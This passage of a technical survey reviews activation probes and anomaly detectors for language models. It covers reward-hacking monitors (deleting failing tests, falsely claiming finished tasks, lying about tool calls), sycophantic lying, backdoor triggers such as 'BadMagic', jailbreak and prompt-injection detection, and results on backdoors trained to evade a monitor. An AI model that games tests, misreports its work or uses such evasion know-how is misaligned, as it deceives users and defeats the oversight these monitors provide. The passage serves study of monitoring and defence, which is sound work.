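They tested this on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters (weights and biases): Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason with low, medium or high effort. The tasks were school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH, AMC and AIME) and programming exercises (LiveCodeBench).

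The probes were compared with two baselines, one using only the question's length and the other only its vocabulary. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, against 0.76 for vocabulary and 0.68 for length. A nonlinear probe, a small network with a hidden layer of its own, did no better than the linear one. The probe's advantage was smaller in programming. It scored 0.91 for the 3-billion-parameter coding model, against 0.86 for vocabulary, and for the DeepSeek model the vocabulary baseline scored slightly higher than the probe.

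The AMC problems also come with difficulty ratings based on human students' results. Probes ranked the problems by human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They were less accurate at ranking them by the model's own success rate, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. The activations evidently carry a good deal of information about which problems people find hard, and these aren't always the ones the model finds hard.

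### Sending each question to a suitable model

A company with several models can use these predictions to decide which one should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and chose the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost

Costs run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight the operator gives them. A model's score is its chance of answering correctly minus λ times its cost. Suppose λ is 0.1, a cheap model costs 0.1, and a strong one costs 1. On an easy question, where their chances are 90% and 95%, the cheap model scores higher, at 0.89 to 0.85. On a hard question, where their chances are 30% and 80%, the strong model does, at 0.70 to 0.29.

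The pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices.

| Who answers the MATH questions | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Model chosen by the probes | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Model chosen with perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.37 |

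The paper reports that the probes matched high effort at about 70% lower cost, but an operator could get most of that saving without probes by using medium effort for every question. Compared with using medium effort for everything, the probes added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for another 78 cents. They sent only about 1% of the questions to the high-effort setting.

The case for routing is stronger when accuracy matters more than cost. With λ at 0, routing with the probes reached 93.1% accuracy for about $26. This was more accurate than any single model in the pool and cheaper than high effort. On AIME 2025's 30 problems, routing matched the best model's 93.3% at roughly two-thirds of its cost. There was little to gain on GSM8K because the small maths model was already as accurate as the expensive ones.

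### What happens when the model reasons for longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their linear probe got worse as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased. The probe's AUROC, averaged over three sets of problems, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH alone rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Results differed greatly between the three sets.

| Linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
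|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

On MATH, the probe did not get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model at high effort got only two of the 30 problems wrong. A different probe score on one of those two could therefore change the AUROC on AIME a lot.

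The nonlinear probe averaged 0.76 at high effort, and the paper concludes that the information is still partly there in a less accessible form. The nonlinear probe's gain over the linear probe also depends on the two AIME failures, since it scored 0.86 on AIME but did slightly worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The AMC results are better evidence of a real decline because they cover nearly 3,000 problems. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 is worth taking seriously, though it is smaller than the headline figure.

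Chance is one of several things that could make success harder to predict from the prompt. The probe reads an activation from before the model sampled any reasoning, and each sampled token can change the reasoning that follows. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 50% chance of solving each question in the other half. A probe that output these exact probabilities would still have an AUROC of only 0.74, because it couldn't predict which attempts would succeed by luck. Taking the most common of five answers reduces this randomness but doesn't remove it.

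Longer reasoning may also fix the errors that are easiest to predict. If the model fails most long problems at low effort, a probe can predict failures well by recognising long problems. Once the model can solve them, the remaining failures may have little in common. The vocabulary baseline on AMC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, as would be expected if the remaining failures were harder to predict by any method.

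Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasise a growing gap between how hard problems are for people and how hard they are for the model. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, including ones it could solve reliably.

### Reading the activations during the reasoning

If the prompt contains too little information, a probe can be applied after the model has started to reason. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a linear probe needed only a few tokens of reasoning before it could predict eventual success well. After eight tokens, it scored more than 0.21 above the best baseline, which scored 0.59. But that baseline used only the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

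Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave difficult maths problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained a probe on activations from throughout the reasoning. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier that used eleven features of the visible text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

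To find when each failed attempt became hopeless, they also restarted the model up to 16 times from various points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. If a model writes a sound argument and then makes a sign error, most restarts from before the error might succeed, while nearly all restarts from after it fail. A probe that reads only the prompt cannot predict that error.

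More than half of the failed attempts, however, were hopeless from the start, so in principle someone could have predicted those failures from the problem and the model alone. Yet even after the 8-billion-parameter model had finished reasoning, the probe missed about 80% of them, giving each at least an even chance of being right. It also missed 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined and 47% of those that another try might have rescued. Its probabilities were still accurate on average, because most attempts in the test succeeded.

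No individual probe located the step that caused the failure more accurately than a simple rule that guessed a late step based on the length of the reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues limit this conclusion to the probe designs, layers and training labels they tried.

### Does the model "know" whether it knows a fact?

Factual questions are different because the model often has to recall a single item. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on such questions. They used an even simpler probe than logistic regression. It takes the average activation before right answers, μ₁, and before wrong answers, μ₀, and measures how far a new activation h lies along the line between them:

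score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, with w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ halfway between the two averages

They trained it on trivia questions and then tried it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%, and trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text |
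|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe usually worked much better than asking the model how confident it was. On every set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was no better than guessing. But for simple arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was a better predictor than the probe. The text classifier beat the probe on the trivia questions for five of the six models, but lost most of its advantage when the subject changed.

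The probe seems to measure something like familiarity, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. But the probe also assigned a high score when the model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

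That would help explain why a direction learned from trivia fails on GSM8K, where a familiar-looking question may still require several correct steps. The activations do contain information about success on GSM8K, since Lugoloobi and colleagues reached 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a probe trained on those problems.

About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a usable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues caution that they tested only one 70-billion-parameter model and labelled each question from a single answer, and that their results may not apply to proprietary models or other architectures.

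### Catching invented facts as the model writes them

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a hallucination, such as an invented court case, so a single prediction for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations by scoring every token as the model produces it.

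To get the labels, the researchers asked models for detailed answers about people, science, court cases and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked whether it found support. The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted mistakes, the procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

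The study compared a linear probe with a version that also trains small additions to the model's weights (LoRA). The main alternative was semantic entropy, which treats disagreement among sampled answers as a sign that the model is making up its answer. This method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The score is 0 when ten answers all agree and 1.61 when they split equally between five meanings.

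| AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The linear probe was more accurate than semantic entropy and needed far less compute, since semantic entropy requires the model to write several answers. Comparing those answers also can't expose a mistake that the model repeats every time. Semantic entropy was more competitive on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where it slightly outperformed the linear probe on maths. The LoRA version of the probe has the drawback that it changes the model's weights, which can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues could nearly eliminate that effect by penalising it during training, but this made detection slightly worse.

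Even the best probe found only about 70% of invented items in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. In an answer with 45 real names and dates and five invented ones, it would flag three or four of the invented ones and four or five of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score got too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced errors meaningfully. They consider the method not reliable enough for production use. It can also miss false claims in which every name is real, such as a real judge assigned to the wrong case.

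A probe on one model could also find fabrications in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text, so it can't be relying only on internal signs of doubt in the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a separate "observer" model read the finished answer and uses a probe on the observer's activations to look for unsupported claims. Because this method doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, customers of a closed model could use it if they can run an open model as the observer.

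On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, this approach reached an AUROC of 0.89 overall, or 0.86 when averaged over the separate tasks. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on the same benchmark, and none scored above 0.57. It used only 500 of the answers and held back a fifth of those for testing, which may explain part of the gap. The overall score in *Grounding Probes* is also higher because some models and tasks produce more fabrications than others.

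Hussain and Kantarcioglu had better results on HaluBench, where models answered questions freely and another model graded the answers. Their supervised probe averaged 0.88 across twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, while methods that learned without labelled errors were close to chance. They also found that several popular benchmarks put the right and wrong answers in the prompt. This let a simple comparison of wording score as high as 0.98, which makes many older results hard to trust.

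### Do these probes transfer between subjects?

Probes often transfer only partially to new kinds of questions, so transfer should be tested rather than assumed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe worked for cities but not for word problems. Obeso and colleagues used a broader training set, and their probe worked on medicine and maths. Lugoloobi and colleagues saw large losses even within maths. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.86 on new MATH problems, while one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.66 on the same problems. They did not test transfer from maths to programming.

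*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), from Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw, found that all the detectors it analysed performed close to random on data unlike their training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent benefit.

One likely reason is that probes learn features that only happen to accompany wrong answers. If a model tends to give longer answers when it is wrong about trivia, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail on a subject where right answers are long too. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and training the probe to predict whether that word is appropriate.

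| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of each combination, every kind of answer is labeled one as often as zero, so the length of an answer can't predict its label. The added word can't predict the label alone either, so the probe has to combine the word with some information about whether the answer is right.

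Bhandari and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on trivia for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two unfamiliar question sets, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 (HaluEval) and 0.57 to 0.68 (PopQA). They beat probes trained with ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also took their input from different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. This is evidence that the signal transfers, though an AUROC of 0.57 would be of little practical use.

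*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well among five related kinds, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the difficulty lay in choosing the right training examples, and an operator can't easily collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of.

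### Reading signs of reward hacking before an action

A model with access to tools can do damage before anyone reads its answer. One failure researchers have tried to catch early is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* starts with two versions of the same model, one trained on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders turn activations from the last four layers into features, which a linear classifier learns to use to distinguish the two versions. The monitor averages the classifier's predictions over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5.

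The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They then tested the monitor on versions of these models it had not seen, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. Measured against GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases caught, and 1 is perfect.) In Llama the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first few tokens would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen.

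The classifier learned to identify which version of the model was running, which is different from detecting when the model cheats, because a model trained to cheat may have unusual activations even when it answers honestly. The paper's stated limits are its single reward-hacking benchmark, its small range of models, its use of another model as judge, and features that may be unstable on new data.

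Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether the same monitor could use an agent's activations at one step to predict its action at the next. Their main test was a text-based household game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

For Qwen, activations alone predicted bad actions in general with an AUROC of only 0.57. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next tokens and information about the situation, such as the previous action, raised this to 0.67. Activations predicted explicit cheating better, with an AUROC of 0.77. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps would catch 68% of the cheating, but only about one in twelve flagged steps would lead to it.

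A high score was often not followed by cheating. The version trained entirely on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but cheated in only 1.9% of its actions. The version with half as much reward hacking in its training averaged 0.89 and cheated in 45%. By these rates, the second version accounted for about three-quarters of all the cheating, so a monitor could do fairly well just by recognising that version. Activations also predicted cheating within that version, with an AUROC of 0.83 in the best setting. This is some evidence that the monitor was not just recognising the version, though that setting had only 39 cases.

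Wilhelm and Kao treat the activation score as a sign that the model is disposed to cheat, which becomes dangerous when it has an opportunity. They acknowledge that their strongest evidence comes from one model family in an artificial environment. Llama never cheated explicitly in the reported game results, so its results can't show whether the score predicts explicit cheating. In a second test, an online shopping task, there were few bad purchases.

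In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled the behaviour of a single model, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the model version. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. Another model checked 136,900 of these for shortcuts. A fixed rule labelled the rest as free of shortcuts, because they had failed the visible tests and left those tests unchanged. Tampering with the tests counted as a shortcut even if it failed. The researchers compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating.

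The best monitor had an average AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds of latency. It combines activations with features of the finished code and tests, so this figure doesn't measure advance warning. A version that uses only activations can score code while the model is still writing it, early enough for an operator to stop the agent before the code runs.

Jiang and colleagues had to provoke most of the cheating. They either told the model to make the tests pass by any means or said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. The model took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt that let it edit only its solution. The monitors still worked when the prompt didn't give the model permission to cheat, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00, but all of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

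## How can a detector flag an unusual input without examples of trouble?

The probes in the previous section learned from labelled failures, which researchers had to collect or, for reward hacking, mostly provoke. Researchers can't label kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. For example, people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and a probe trained on older jailbreaks may miss the new ones. An anomaly detector needs only normal activations, which any working service produces in large numbers.

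*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well text monitors detect kinds of failure that were missing from their training data. Ready-made monitors were trained on so much safety data that it's hard to find a failure that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. In that data, every call to an outside tool succeeded and was labelled "safe". In one test case, a call failed, the model told the user that it had worked, and the monitor did not flag the lie.

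On average, the monitors caught 39% of the unfamiliar failures at a low false positive rate. Adding two anomaly detectors raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than switching to a monitor 20 times as large. One detector uses activations, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. The gain therefore can't be attributed entirely to inspecting hidden layers.

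### Measuring distance from normal

The obvious way to score a new activation is to measure how far it lies from the average normal one. But ordinary distance ignores two facts about hidden units: some vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes both into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation and μ is the average of normal activations. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how closely each pair of units moves together. For a single unit, D is the number of standard deviations between x and μ.

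Suppose two hidden units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other nearly always is too. The formula then becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2·0.9·x₁·x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

| Activation | Ordinary distance | D² | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 0.45 / 0.19 = 2.4 | 1.5 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 2.1 | 8.55 / 0.19 = 45 | 6.7 |

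A value of 1.5 or −1.5 is ordinary for either unit alone, but the combination in the second activation is unusual. If normal activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 31% of them lie at least as far out as the first activation, but only about one in six billion lies as far out as the second.

Σ is hard to estimate for real models. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred examples cannot determine them. Engineers work around this by collecting far more data, adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, or ignoring some of the correlations.

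### From image classifiers to language models

The standard version for image classifiers dates from 2018. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the detector averages the last hidden layer's activations over the training examples in each category, then measures the distance from a new input's activations to the nearest average. With a cat-and-dog classifier, the detector flags a picture only if its activations are far from both the cat average and the dog average.

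According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Podolskiy and colleagues later used Mahalanobis distance on Transformers that sort users' requests by purpose, and got state-of-the-art results at spotting requests with an unfamiliar purpose. More recent work uses the method to detect jailbreaks and hallucinations.

Other methods don't assume a bell-shaped distribution. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) ranks each unit's activation among those that true statements produce. If 4 of 99 reference values are at least as high, the new value gets a p-value of (1 + 4) / (1 + 99), or 5%. In ordinary data, about 5% of values should rank that high. The method searches for a group of sentences and units in which many more values rank that high.

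Rateike and colleagues tested the scan on statements about cities, a tenth of which were false. In layer 20 of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, one version of the scan found 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. A supervised classifier trained on other topics found 74% of the false statements, but only 33% of those it flagged were false. In BERT, an older and much smaller model, neither approach did much better than flagging sentences at random. Because the scan looks for groups, it needs a batch of inputs and suits an audit better than live monitoring.

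### Scoring the change from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how the activation changes between layers instead of at the activation itself. They expect these changes to be smooth for ordinary prompts and abrupt when an attack diverts the model. Their monitor reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything:

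1. Run 200 normal prompts through the model. For each layer ℓ, record the change to the next one, δ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. For every number in δ, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the normal prompts.
3. For a new prompt, score each layer by how unusual its changes are: s = √(Σ ((δ − μ)/σ)²), where the sum runs over all the numbers in δ.
4. Rescale the layer scores so that a typical value and a typical spread mean the same in every layer.
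5. Combine the layer scores into one Mahalanobis distance. If it exceeds a threshold, withhold the reply.

Dividing by σ makes the score sensitive to numbers that normally vary little. If one number usually rises by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise of 0.7 is five standard deviations above the usual rise. If another usually rises by 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a rise of 4 is only half a standard deviation above. The combined score is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.0, nearly all of it from the first number.

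Step 3 ignores correlations, so it would give both points in the earlier example the same score, 2.1. Step 5 accounts for correlations, but only between layers. For a 32-layer model, this requires a 32 by 32 table, which is small enough to estimate from 200 prompts with a standard correction for noise. The whole calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they planted backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse to help whenever a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", appeared. The monitor let through about 1% of triggered prompts on three of the models and 4% on Llama-3-8B.

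Those averages leave out two of the 56 backdoored models, one based on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B, where about 77% of triggered prompts got through. Min and colleagues excluded them because the models produced backdoor-like output even without a trigger, so their normal and triggered activations nearly overlapped. But someone who downloads a model can't know beforehand whether it has this problem. If a model already misbehaves on the prompts used to define normal, the detector treats that misbehaviour as normal. Including the two models raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama-3 and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

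Jailbreaks stood out most in early layers, hidden instructions mostly in the middle, and backdoors in later layers, at a depth that depended on the model. This variation is the main reason for reading every layer. Reading every layer also makes evasion harder. Min and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty for scoring high on the monitor, as an attacker who knew the method might. A moderate penalty did not help the attacker. With the heaviest penalty, 76.5% of triggered prompts evaded the monitor for one type of backdoor, but only 16.5% and 4% did for two others. A monitor that read a single layer missed at least 90% for all three types.

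### Measuring distance only on common features

When an activation has many units, irrelevant variation can hide a real anomaly. Suppose 4,096 independent units each have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts one of them by 5. A normal input's squared distance from the mean averages 4,096 and typically varies by about 90, while the shift adds only 25. If the detector used just 100 units, including the shifted one, the normal variation would be about 14, and the shift would stand out.

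Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to cut the activation down in this way. They start from the observation that similar inputs share most of their active sparse-autoencoder features. Their simpler method works as follows:

1. Collect about 206,000 safe examples and record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the model's reply. Use four-fifths of the examples for the next steps.
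2. Convert each activation into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them zero.
3. Sort the examples into 50 to 200 clusters of similar inputs, and compute the centre of each cluster.
4. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
5. For a new input, find the nearest centre and add up the absolute differences from it on the kept features.

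With three kept features, a centre at (2, 0.5, 1) and a new input at (2.5, 0.5, 3), the score is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5. Because the method reads the end of the reply, it can take account of what the model wrote, which Min and colleagues' monitor cannot. However, it can only give a warning after the model has written the reply.

Chen and colleagues found that safe and harmful inputs within a cluster activated nearly the same kept features, but at different strengths. The choice of features may partly explain the overlap, because a feature that responds only to harmful content would rarely be active on safe data, so step 4 would discard it.

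The second method learns a separate set of features for each cluster. It rebuilds an input's activation from its cluster's features and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. If an input is unlike the rest of its cluster, its activation should be harder to rebuild from those features.

### How the detectors compare on six models

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with older anomaly detectors and a supervised probe on three kinds of harmful material: replies to requests for harmful content, toxic language, and jailbreaks from eight attack methods. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the share of harmful cases caught at a 5% false positive rate.

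| Model | Supervised probe | Best detector without labels, by AUROC | Plain Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.99 (96%) | 0.91 (68%) | 0.89 (46%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 (91%) | 0.94 (46%) | 0.91 (41%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.99 (96%) | 0.94 (64%) | 0.91 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 (95%) | 0.93 (73%) | 0.84 (42%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.98 (94%) | 0.90 (64%) | 0.90 (64%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.98 (88%) | 0.79 (36%) | 0.76 (26%) |

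The best unlabelled detectors come fairly close to the probe in AUROC on the five larger models, but they compare less well on detection rate. On Llama 3, an unlabelled detector with an AUROC of 0.94 catches fewer than half of the harmful cases, while the probe catches nine in ten.

The best detector also differs from model to model. Chen and colleagues' methods had the highest AUROC on four of the six. On Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B, a Gaussian mixture did best. This older technique describes normal data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Averaged over the five larger models, the learned method caught 62% of harmful cases at the 5% rate, the Gaussian mixture 61%, plain Mahalanobis distance 48%, and the simpler of the new methods 47%. An operator would lose little by trying the old techniques first.

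The evidence for using only a few features is also mixed. Measuring distance using only common features barely changed the AUROC on the three 8-billion-parameter models, but raised it by 0.12 on GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.09 on Gemma. When Chen and colleagues picked the most common features separately for each cluster, which is closer to the idea behind the method, the average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.79.

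Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires harmful examples to compute. This affects how their results apply to a new kind of failure, because an operator with only normal data would have no way to tell which settings to use. The choice matters a lot on some models. On Ministral, 50 clusters gave an AUROC of 0.91, but 25 or 100 gave 0.77.

The other feature favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of harm. Its lead shows how much labels help when someone already knows what the harm looks like. The comparison doesn't show how well the probe would detect a kind of harm absent from its training data, which is the situation that motivates anomaly detection.

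### How to set the threshold

An operator can set the detector's threshold without any examples of failure. The operator chooses a tolerable false positive rate, scores some normal inputs that weren't used to build the detector, and sets the threshold so that this fraction of them scores above it. For a 10% rate and 200 normal prompts, the threshold goes just below the 20 highest scores.

Min and colleagues had only 200 normal prompts and had to use the same prompts to build the detector and set its threshold. A detector tends to give low scores to the examples it was fitted on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low. They therefore removed one prompt at a time, refitted the last stage of the detector on the other 199, and scored the removed prompt.

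Even so, the detector flagged roughly 12% to 22% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the model and the threat, instead of the intended 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. But chance should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and the rate was below 10% in only two of the 56 backdoor tests. A systematic cause seems more likely. One possible cause is that the means and standard deviations from step 2 still included the prompt that was supposed to be left out.

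A service where real trouble is rare would need a false-alarm rate much lower than 10%, and setting a threshold for that takes much more data. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms among 200 normal prompts is only a fifth of a prompt, so 200 prompts are far too few to locate the threshold. With about 10,000 normal prompts, ten would be above it.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of inputs. Chen and colleagues set one threshold for Llama 3 that flagged 5% of safe examples overall, then looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples each. The threshold flagged none of the safe examples in 71 of these clusters, but more than half of them in seven. People whose ordinary requests fall into one of those seven would often set off alarms, and the operator couldn't tell this from the 5% average.

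### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A threshold controls how often harmless inputs raise an alarm, but it cannot make the alarm a test for harm. Min and colleagues showed this by giving their monitor harmful requests, first in various disguises and then in plain words.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to play an AI without rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
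| Request followed by machine-made gibberish | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gentler role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request in plain words | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompt | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3, the monitor flagged plainly worded harmful requests only about twice as often as harmless prompts. It reacted mostly to the wording used to disguise harmful requests. The monitor did much better on the larger Qwen model, though its 92% flag rate is partly due to it flagging more prompts of every kind.

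LLMScan, a supervised detector, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the plain requests for all four models, compared with 0.65 to 0.94 for the anomaly detector. It was trained on labelled attacks and also had the advantage of running each model 65 to 113 times per prompt. Still, its success means that harmful requests differ from harmless ones inside the model, though not always by being far from the average.

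Prompt injection is an even clearer example. An attacker plants instructions in material that a user asks the model to process, such as an email. One test email with an odd but harmless instruction to answer in a simple cipher scored 19.0 on Llama-3, far above the threshold of 5.2. Another test hid an instruction in a programming question to insert code that would let an outsider control the computer. This scored 3.7, below the threshold of 5.6 and even below the 4.2 that the same question scored without the attack. Malicious code stands out less among other code than in an email, and the monitor caught every code injection in emails but, on Llama-3, only 43% of those in programming questions.

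The monitor also misses wrong answers, for a similar reason. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for predicting which ones a model would get wrong was between 0.48 and 0.58 on the three models tested, which is close to chance. The questions are ordinary, and the monitor finishes scoring them before the model starts to answer. Min and colleagues found that wrong answers went with more uneven scores across layers on Llama-3, but the evidence was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2.

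Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the distance formula cannot fully solve this problem. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of only 0.54. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without using the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its hidden layer represented dogs much like cats. Similarly, the small network in the first section produced the hidden values (0, 0) for two quite different inputs.

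Sometimes the layer keeps the difference, but the detector can't identify which features contain it. When Li and colleagues used known anomalies to choose the most relevant directions in the hidden layer, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others. An operator who doesn't know what the next failure will look like therefore can't choose the right directions in advance.

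Language models learn from far more varied data than a three-category classifier does, so they probably discard less. They still give distance-based detectors trouble. On every model that Chen and colleagues tested, there were clusters in which harmful inputs lay closer to the centre than safe ones. In those clusters, a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms. (An ordinary-looking input can also produce its answer by an unusual internal route, which the next section takes up.)

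### When normal use changes

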